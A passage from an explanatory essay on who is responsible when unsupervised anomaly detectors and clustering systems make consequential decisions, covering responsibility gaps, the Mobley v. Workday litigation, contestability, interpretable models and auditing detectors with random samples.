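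The third premise fits only some unsupervised systems. An autoencoder that the agency trained last year and has not changed since gives the same record the same score every time, so the agency can test it on old claims to see whom it flags before using it on new ones. The premise better fits a detector that retrains itself every night, which is more like the elevator.

### Does learning without labels widen the gap?

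It may be harder to say who is answerable for what a system finds when it learns without supervision. Someone who builds a supervised fraud model decides that it should look for fraud, and investigators supply the examples. A clustering program creates the categories itself. If a bank's program puts certain people in cluster 7, nobody may have thought of them as a group before. Matthias notes that the designer of a neural network at least defines its inputs and outputs "and their interpretation", but nobody can say what cluster 7 means until the program has formed it.

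But a cluster has no effect on anyone until a person decides what to do with it. Somebody at the bank decided to refuse loans to cluster 7, and somebody at the agency decided to investigate unusual claims. In a supervised model, the labels already include an interpretation, so an organization can more easily pretend that its decision followed directly from the data. Without labels, the organization has to interpret what the system finds, so the decision that caused harm is easier to trace, even though the harmful category is harder to foresee.

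People also chose the data, the features, the number of clusters and the threshold. If the agency has 50,000 claims, a threshold that flags the top 2% leads to 1,000 investigations, and one that flags the top 0.5% leads to 250.

A defender of the gap could reply that none of these people could have foreseen what would happen to this particular woman. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, answers this kind of objection with the example of a driver with epilepsy. The driver knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible for knowingly taking the risk.

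The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Agencies that use anomaly detectors can now rarely claim that a harm was unforeseeable, because researchers have warned for years that these detectors can over-flag minorities, and an agency that didn't know this should have found out. The claim is more convincing for a harm that reasonable testing would have missed.

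Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that people can be answerable without fault. On his account, a person is answerable if they caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the parents by treating the death as none of his concern. He owes them an explanation and an acknowledgment of his part in it.

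By this standard the software company, the agency and the caseworker may all owe the woman an answer, so there is an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap. Kiener acknowledges that this abundance creates its own practical difficulties. The standard also leaves open how much each person must have contributed to count as a cause. An engineer who wrote one small component of the detector may be too remote from the suspended payments.

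Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist but thinks some of them are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and leaving them to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. This argument fits benefit checks poorly, because the agency could usually keep paying people while it investigates.

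Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "responsibility" for several things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the responsibility gap into four. The table shows how each applies to the flagged claim.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise here |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and nobody could have predicted this flag |
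| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to others | The caseworker doesn't know why the claim scored highly |
| Public accountability | A public body that explains its decisions to a public forum | The company made important design choices and keeps them secret |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and act on it | Engineers test the detector's speed, but nobody checks whom it flags |

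The division is useful because the gaps need different remedies. A more interpretable detector would help the caseworker explain the flag, but it would not give anyone the job of checking for unequal treatment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that such gaps can arise without machine learning. This may have happened with the Dutch student-grant formula, since no official appears to have caused its disparity deliberately.

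### One claim, many hands

In most cases many people are responsible, each for a small part, and outsiders can't tell who did what. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The Cambridge chapter illustrates it with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. It was hard to say how much responsibility each of them had.

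The same thing can happen to the benefit claim as it passes from the company to the agency and then to the caseworker.

| | What they decided | What they could say in their defense |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | The type of detector, its default settings, and how to test it | The agency chose the data and the threshold |
| Agency managers | The features, the threshold, and the policy of suspending payments | The company assured us that the detector worked, and caseworkers have the final say |
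| Caseworker | To suspend this woman's payments | The system flagged the claim, and I followed the policy |

Each defense is partly true. Bovens describes four options for a forum, which can hold to account the whole organization, its most senior official, any member of it, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest, but it requires a record of who decided what. For the woman, holding the whole agency to account is the most practical option, because she doesn't have to find out whose choice caused the flag. But the agency can pay compensation out of public money without changing anything.

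When forums hold an individual responsible, they may choose the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers instead of the person.

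Suppose the agency's 1,000 flags arrive every month, and ten caseworkers each have 150 working hours to deal with them. That gives them 90 minutes per flag, including letters, phone calls and home visits. If a caseworker wrongly stops someone's payments after a hurried check, an inquiry may call it human error. But the managers had more control over the error rate than the caseworker did, because they could have raised the threshold so that only 250 claims were flagged, leaving six hours for each.

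The opposite failure is that nobody takes responsibility. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that separate the people affected by a decision from anyone who could change it. For example, the airline employee who tells passengers their flight is canceled can't reverse the decision or pass their anger on to whoever made it. At the benefits agency, the caseworker can blame the computer, the company doesn't deal with the public, and the managers see only monthly totals.

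Unsupervised detectors make particularly good accountability sinks because they rate cases as unusual without predicting wrongdoing. If an agency's supervised model wrongly predicts that a claimant is committing fraud, the agency can count the error. But if an anomaly detector rates her claim as unusual, that rating remains true even after an investigation clears her. The agency could therefore investigate thousands of honest people without recording a single error by the detector.

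Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. The agency could therefore let caseworkers dismiss flags without having to justify themselves, and require managers to review how many flags turn out to be groundless.

### What could she dispute?

A decision is contestable if the person affected can challenge it before someone with the power to change it. Telling that person "your record is unusual" gives them little to challenge, since the statement is probably correct. They would do better to challenge the information and assumptions behind the decision, but each challenge depends on records that the agency that made the decision may not have kept.

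| What she could dispute | Example | Records she would need |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The agency listed her sister's children as hers | Her record exactly as the detector scored it, and where each entry came from |
| The comparison | Her household is ordinary for people who share housing | Whose claims the detector learned from, and what counted as usual |
| The inference | Unusual households commit no more fraud than others | Results of past investigations, including a random sample of unflagged claims |
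| The response | A request for documents would have been enough | The caseworker's reasons and the agency's policy |
| The overall pattern | The detector flags migrant families more often | Flag rates for each group |

The agency also has to keep the version of the detector that produced the score. Suppose the score depends only on household size, measured as the squared number of standard deviations from the average, and the agency flags scores above 10. In March the average household has two people and the standard deviation is 1. The woman's household of six scores

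$$\left(\frac{6-2}{1}\right)^2=16$$

and the detector flags her claim. By June, more large families have applied, so the average is three and the standard deviation is 1.5. The same household now scores

$$\left(\frac{6-3}{1.5}\right)^2=4$$

If a tribunal reran the detector in June, the woman would no longer be flagged. To reproduce the March flag, the tribunal would need the average, standard deviation and threshold from March, along with her record as it stood then.

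She doesn't need all of this herself. Where she has a legal right to an explanation, it should get her a plain account of the main reasons for the decision. The agency could show the exact threshold to the tribunal in confidence instead of publishing it. The agency should also have to prove that unusual claims are worth investigating, because only it has the results of past investigations.

Even a well-documented appeal is of limited use if it takes six months and the woman has no income in the meantime. Continuing her payments until the tribunal decides would avoid this, at the risk of paying some people who are not entitled. Appeals are also a poor way to find systematic errors, because many people never appeal.

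### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case on these questions is about hiring. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, rather than the employers that had rejected him. He alleged in a federal court in California that the company's screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three tools at issue. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the tools using different training data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It is unclear whether any of these tools learned without outcome labels, so the case concerns opaque screening software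 in general rather than unsupervised learning.

In July 2024 the court allowed Mobley's claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, a summary by the law firm Akin, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that employers had delegated this role.

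In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue the age claim together. She reasoned that Workday's recommendations had allegedly made them all "compete on unequal footing", according to People of Color in Tech (2026). More than 15,000 people have since joined. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring this kind of claim, according to HR Dive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July the court refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately.

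A ruling on June 22, 2026 does the most to address the problem of many hands. Workday had argued that, under California law, its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the court disagreed. A company that carries out regulated hiring activities for an employer can be directly liable for its own part in them. The judge also let one applicant argue that the software used signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability, but dismissed another applicant's race claim because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

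The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Privilege may encourage companies to test their software candidly, but it can also keep the results from the people best placed to challenge them.

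The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups of applicants, which Workday says could include millions of people. On November 10, 2026, the company asked the court to refuse and to break up the existing age group. It argues that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

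These are arguments, not findings, but they show how missing records can protect a defendant. To join the group bringing the age claim, people must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Rejected applicants can't know whether that happened unless Workday or the employer kept a log and discloses it. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

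### Public bodies and secret code

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the nonprofit Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, which campaigns for open government, had asked for the code after finding that BOSCO had wrongly turned people down. The government had refused, citing intellectual property and security.

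BOSCO applies fixed eligibility rules, so a programmer can read the code and check whether it follows the law. An order to disclose source code would reveal much less about an anomaly detector. The code might contain only a standard formula for measuring distance, while the averages that made the woman's household look unusual would come from other people's claims. To hold an agency to account for such a detector, a court would have to order disclosure of the trained model and a description of the data used to train it.

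## Should such systems be used in consequential decisions?

A court can order an agency to disclose a trained detector, but disclosure doesn't settle whether the agency should use one. Some researchers want to keep black boxes out of consequential decisions, while others would accept them if tests show they work. Both sides mostly have supervised models in mind, and several of their arguments change when there are no outcome labels.

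### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends interpretable models, which people can understand directly. The usual alternative is to keep the black box and explain it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. An imitation that agreed with the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. If it agrees in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about the black box in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which those are. Even a good imitation may use different features from the black box. For example, a simple model could imitate a reoffending score by using race, although the score itself uses only age and criminal record, which correlate with race.

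Many organizations accept black boxes because they expect interpretable models to be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more, because it let the researchers find and correct problems in the data. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs but is no more accurate than three rules based on age and past crimes.

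A long list of inputs also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. These errors are a particular problem for anomaly detectors because they often make a record look more unusual.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes from tasks with known outcomes. An agency without outcome labels can't show that its black box detects more fraud than a simpler model would. This strengthens Rudin's case for interpretable models on data in tables, because the agency would accept opacity without knowing whether it gained anything. The case is weaker for X-rays and free text, which have no short list of meaningful features. A readable model can also still be unfair, as the Dutch student-grant rule showed.

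### Is there a right to an explanation?

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people need explanations to protect their interests in institutions they can't avoid, by influencing the rules, planning around them and challenging mistakes. One of her examples is a secret scoring model that Washington, D.C., used when deciding which teachers to fire. The teachers could not find anyone to explain the model to them.

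Vredenburgh's proposal is fairly modest. Organizations would describe their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people use this information, but they would not have to explain every calculation. She illustrates this with an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the system would assume an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. It might then demand repayment of benefits for the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing. After campaigners publicized the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing exactly how the system had processed their own records.

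A general description of an anomaly detector is less useful, since learning that a record is unusual gives claimants little to challenge. Claimants would find it even harder to plan. Vredenburgh wants organizations to tell people what generally causes the outcome they care about, such as what helps borrowers repay, but an unsupervised model doesn't use any such outcome. Claimants could only try to look ordinary, and what is ordinary depends on other claimants.

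Her standard also varies with the stakes. She would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply when a system distributes serious harms or entitlements, but would allow more abstract explanations when it distributes benefits. A welfare agency would therefore need a detector that people can understand, while an employer ranking CVs might have more freedom.

*No right to an explanation* argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Explanation is also difficult in practice when a system has to discover its criteria instead of applying ones set in advance, because a description simple enough for people to check may omit much of what makes the system accurate. Unsupervised systems often have to discover their criteria, but an organization can't appeal to lost accuracy unless it has measured accuracy.

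MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarizes Seth Lazar's argument that the public as a whole must be able to know and challenge how those in power govern. Opaque systems may make this impossible, which gives public agencies a reason to avoid black boxes even where an explanation would not help the individual.

### Can tested reliability replace understanding?

Some defenders of black boxes argue that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that rejecting a more accurate tool because it can't be explained can harm patients. Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors have also been misled by plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue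 would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view by applying computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had earlier set out for computer simulations, to medical AI. The theory implies that doctors can justifiably believe a black box's results if the process that produces them is usually right. Durán and Jongsma add that making an algorithm transparent only moves the problem to the tool that explains it, which may be opaque too. That is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, but it doesn't apply to models that are readable from the start.

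The theory relies on four kinds of evidence, some of which are hard to get without outcome labels.

| Evidence of reliability | What an organization can learn without outcome labels |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the program computes its scores correctly, but not whether high scores indicate fraud or disease |
| Robustness analysis | Whether the results survive changes to the settings. A stable detector can still be consistently wrong |
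| Past successes and failures | Very little, unless somebody has checked the results of earlier use |
| Expert knowledge | Whether the features and the flagged cases look sensible, but not what the detector missed |

Durán and Jongsma describe testing a model on cases that people have already labeled, so their defense doesn't cover an unsupervised detector until somebody labels cases for it, including ones it didn't flag. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that the precision of unsupervised detectors often exceeded 75%, but that the studies had not systematically measured what share of all errors the detectors caught. The test cases should also come from the setting where the organization will use the system, since the Clever Hans findings show that a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons.

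Even a reliable result may not justify a particular action. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both would be putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. The gap is wider for anomaly detectors, because a fraud office can be certain that a claim is unusual and still have no good reason to investigate it.

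### Checking a detector with a random sample

An organization can get the missing evidence by investigating some of the cases its detector did not flag. Suppose a benefits agency screens 100,000 claims a year and investigates all 4,000 that its detector flags. It also investigates 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims from each of two groups, A and B. Sampling the groups separately ensures that the agency has enough claims to study from B, the smaller group. If it drew all 2,000 at random from the unflagged claims as a whole, only about 380 would come from B.

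| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Fraudulent among flagged | 240 (10%) | 160 (10%) |
| Unflagged | 77,600 | 18,400 |
| Fraudulent in random sample of 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| Estimated frauds missed | 776 | 184 |
| Estimated share of fraud caught | 24% | 47% |
| Estimated false positive rate | 2.7% | 7.3% |

If investigators find *T* frauds among a group's flagged claims, and *m* frauds in a random sample of *n* from its *U* unflagged claims, then

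$$\text{estimated share of fraud caught}=\frac{T}{T+U\,\frac{m}{n}}$$

For group A, this is 240/(240 + 776), or 24%.

The sample shows that the detector beats random selection, since 10% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with about 1.4% of all claims. It also shows that honest people in group B are almost three times as likely to be investigated as honest people in group A. This second finding is reliable even with a small sample, because undetected fraud barely affects false positive rates.

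The share of fraud caught is much less certain. With ten frauds in each sample, the true figure could plausibly be from 14% to 39% in group A and from 32% to 65% in group B. The detector probably catches a larger share of group B's fraud, but the agency can't say how much larger.

When fraud is rare, the margin of error on the number of missed frauds is roughly 1.96/√*m*, as a fraction of the estimate, where *m* is the number of frauds found in the sample. Ten frauds give a margin of about 62%. To reduce it to 20%, the agency would need to find about 96 frauds in each sample, which would take about 9,600 random investigations per group, or 19,200 in total. That is nearly five times the number of flagged claims. Checking equal opportunity therefore takes many more investigations than checking for unequal false positives.

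It could save some effort by sampling more heavily where fraud seems more likely. For example, it could investigate 10% of claims that scored just below the threshold and 1% of the rest. Each fraud found in the first group would then stand for 10 in the population, and each fraud found in the second for 100.

The agency should have a computer choose the sample, because staff might avoid difficult cases. Investigators shouldn't know which claims the detector flagged, or they may search those more thoroughly. The agency should repeat the check as fraud changes, and keep paying people while it investigates them, since about 1,980 of the 2,000 people in the sample will have done nothing wrong.

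Collecting labels also weakens one reason for using an unsupervised detector. After a year the agency would have 420 confirmed frauds and could begin training a supervised model, if it corrected for investigating some claims more often than others.

A bank has no correct answer to check its customer clusters against, but it can test the decisions it bases on them. If it normally refuses loans to customers in cluster 7, it could lend to a random sample of them and see how many repay.

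### Do critics hold software to a double standard?

Human decisions can be opaque too. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott et al., 2019) argues that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so demand too much of software. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. For instance, a loan officer swayed by an applicant's neat appearance might sincerely cite the applicant's income as the reason for the decision.

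Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that such systems should be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard of transparency, and describe two kinds of situation that justify one.

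The second premise is doubtful because, if people and software are both too opaque, perhaps both should improve. Anomaly detection also raises a problem for the first premise. An investigator who calls a claim suspicious may be wrong about their own motives, but they are judging whether the claimant committed fraud, and someone can ask them why they think so. A detector only identifies unusual claims, so its operator has to supply the reason for treating them as suspicious.

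The argument does support testing people as strictly as software. An agency could compare how much fraud it finds in claims its detector flags, claims experienced staff pick, and claims chosen at random. If the staff's picks contain no more fraud than the random ones, their ability to give reasons has little value.

### Does software make discrimination easier to prove?

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the program that builds it using past data. If an employer keeps both programs, the data and the stated objective, an investigator can change the sex recorded for an applicant and rerun the scoring program to see whether the score changes, which is impossible with a manager's decision. But they warn that without rules on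 record-keeping, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect than it is now.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that examining human decision-makers almost certainly costs more than examining a model, because it may require affidavits, testimony and tests for bias. Opaque models take more resources to examine than transparent ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues limit their analysis to programs that predict an outcome and note that others need separate treatment. Much of their argument also applies to unsupervised systems. An agency can save each version of its detector, rerun it on the same case with a smaller household, and log every case in which staff overrule it. But an unsupervised system's objective is less informative. A court can ask whether sales revenue was a reasonable thing for a hiring model to predict, but it can't tell from an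 autoencoder's objective of minimizing reconstruction error why the agency thought that unusual people deserved investigation.

Finding the cause of a disparity is also harder, because without outcome labels the investigator can't tell whether fraud rates really differ between groups. Software can therefore make it easier to show that an unsupervised system treats groups differently, but the reason may still be unclear. The Workday case shows that even good records are of little use to people who can't get them.

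### Reasons to use unsupervised methods

The best reason to use such systems is that they can find problems nobody has thought to look for. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* explains that most hospital warning software applies fixed rules, so it catches only the errors it was programmed to catch. Sometimes there isn't enough information to write a rule, as when a drug's label omits doses for children. *Detecting Insurance Fraud with Isolation Forests* (2021) found that anomaly scores predicted fraud even after accounting for an insurer's rule-based risk score. The anomaly scores were especially helpful with fraudulent claims that people had flagged as suspicious but the automated rules had not.

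Labels can also be expensive or wrong. Hêche and colleagues found that studies with expert-labeled errors tended to have small datasets. One study instead treated canceled prescriptions as errors, although only about 70% of them were. Training a system without investigators' fraud verdicts also avoids copying their prejudices.

Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, show that an unsupervised system doesn't have to be a black box. They looked for overbilling in 11.2 million hospital claims to Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people. They used one detector for high spending given patients' characteristics and medical history, another for rare combinations of diagnostic codes, and a third for billing that differed from that of similar hospitals. They combined the three detectors' rankings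 by voting and gave auditors reasons for each hospital's position.

Of the method's top 50 hospitals, 21 (42%) appeared in Justice Department press releases about fraud, compared with 5% of hospitals nationally. Prosecutors don't catch every fraud, so some of the other 29 hospitals may also have overbilled. But the press releases also reflect whom prosecutors chose to pursue. If prosecutors and the method both concentrate on the same kinds of hospital, the comparison could exaggerate how well the method works. The researchers recommend using it to guide further investigation and say that its explanations would not meet a legal standard of proof.

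Auditing is another good use. Clustering can reveal where a system treats people differently, and BiLRP revealed the irrelevant text in the COVID-19 X-rays, both without outcome labels. A mistake in an audit may waste the auditor's time, but it doesn't directly deprive anyone of a job or a benefit.

### A system in use, with measured benefits

The best evidence from a working system comes from hospitals. *Better medicine through machine learning* describes MedAware, a commercial anomaly detector that flags prescriptions that are improbable for the patient.

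*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports on the use of MedAware at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rule-based system, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts. The alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to "over 8 times as many prescribing changes".

The last figure is probably a rate per alert, like the figure for relevance. Suppose the old system produced 10,000 alerts and doctors changed their prescriptions after 5% of them, or 500. MedAware would then produce about 100 alerts and 40 changes. The main benefit would be less wasted attention, and doctors might correct fewer prescriptions overall. If the figure is instead a total, the benefit is much larger.

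At two Boston hospitals, researchers checked a random sample of MedAware's alerts against patients' charts and judged 79.7% clinically valid. The older software would not have generated 68.2% of the alerts. The researchers estimated that each alert could save more than $60 by preventing harm to outpatients. But a sample of alerts can't show how many errors the system missed, and these results don't show whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

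Evidence of benefit is weaker elsewhere. Giordano, Cagliero and colleagues developed an unsupervised money-laundering detector using more than two billion transactions and put it into production at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The bank's experts validated its performance, which is useful evidence but doesn't show how much crime the detector prevents. The US tax service's auditors found that it had no adequate process for checking whether its models were an improvement.

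### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

A common compromise is to let software choose the cases and people make the decisions. This works only if reviewers can tell correct flags from mistaken ones. In the earlier example, the agency flagged 4,000 claims, of which 400 were fraudulent. If caseworkers dismissed 90% of the flags at random, they would keep about 40 fraudulent claims and 360 honest ones, so about 90% of the people still under suspicion would be honest, the same share as before.

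*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of medication alerts. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It also cites a study of a rule-based system that made an average of 4.8 remarks per patient. 85% of the remarks required no action, so on average fewer than one remark per patient did.

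These reviewers were willing to disagree with the software, so automation bias isn't inevitable. But in some settings, most of the alerts they dismissed deserved attention. The alerts came mainly from rule-based systems, so the figures may not apply to anomaly detectors. Too many false alarms would probably cause similar problems with either, though, so the low number of alerts at Sheba may matter as much as their accuracy.

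Hospitals are also a favorable setting for review. A pharmacist can perhaps resolve a dose alert in minutes by checking the patient's chart, while a caseworker may need weeks to find out whether an unusual household is committing fraud. Review can introduce new disparities, as it did when Dutch officials chose which students to visit. Since reviewers normally see only flagged cases, they can't correct what the detector misses.

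### Exploration, readable clusters and bans

A stricter compromise is to use black boxes only to explore data. Rudin accepts that they can help researchers discover patterns, but generally does not want them as the final product. A fraud office could use an autoencoder to find a suspicious billing pattern, have investigators check it, and then write an explicit rule for future claims. The rule might still discriminate, but outsiders could read it and the office could test it. However, fraudsters may have changed tactics by the time the rule is ready.

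For clustering, an organization could build groups from short rules, such as "tenants who earn less than €20,000". This is better than using simple rules to explain an opaque clustering afterwards, for the reason Rudin gives. Rules that match 90% of the original assignments misdescribe one person in ten. The organization can also measure how much less compact the readable clusters are without outcome labels, by comparing total distances from the cluster centres. But a readable cluster can still be a bad reason to refuse someone a loan.

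Bans make the most sense when they target particular uses. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria for screening air passengers. By similar reasoning, lawmakers could forbid agencies from stopping a benefit because of an anomaly score alone. A ban on every system with an unsupervised component would be far too broad, since it would cover anything built on a pretrained language model and many auditing tools.

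### Conditions for particular uses

Whether an unsupervised system is acceptable depends largely on what happens to the people it singles out and whether anyone can later find out if it was right.

| Use | Can anyone check the result? | Reasonable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription alerts | Usually, from the patient's chart | Keep alerts few, and regularly check some prescriptions that triggered none |
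| Choosing hospitals to audit | Yes, though audits are slow | Give auditors the reasons for each flag, and audit some hospitals at random |
| Benefit fraud checks | Yes, by investigating | Use a readable detector, investigate a random sample, compare groups, and keep paying people meanwhile |
| Ranking CVs | Partly, for people the employer interviews or hires | Compare selection rates by job, and interview some low-ranked applicants at random |
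| Refusing loans by cluster | Only by lending to some of its members | Don't refuse anyone because of the cluster alone |
| Finding disease subtypes | Sometimes, from later research | Don't base treatment on a subtype until studies at other hospitals confirm it |

An agency that can't afford random checks alongside its detector could replace the detector with random selection, as the Dutch student-grant agency did. In the earlier example, 4,000 random investigations would find about 54 frauds instead of the detector's 400. They would also give honest people in both groups the same 4% chance of being investigated, instead of 2.7% in one group and 7.3% in the other. The agency would have to decide whether finding about 350 more frauds justifies that difference in treatment, and it could measure the trade-off only if it had already investigated some unflagged claims.
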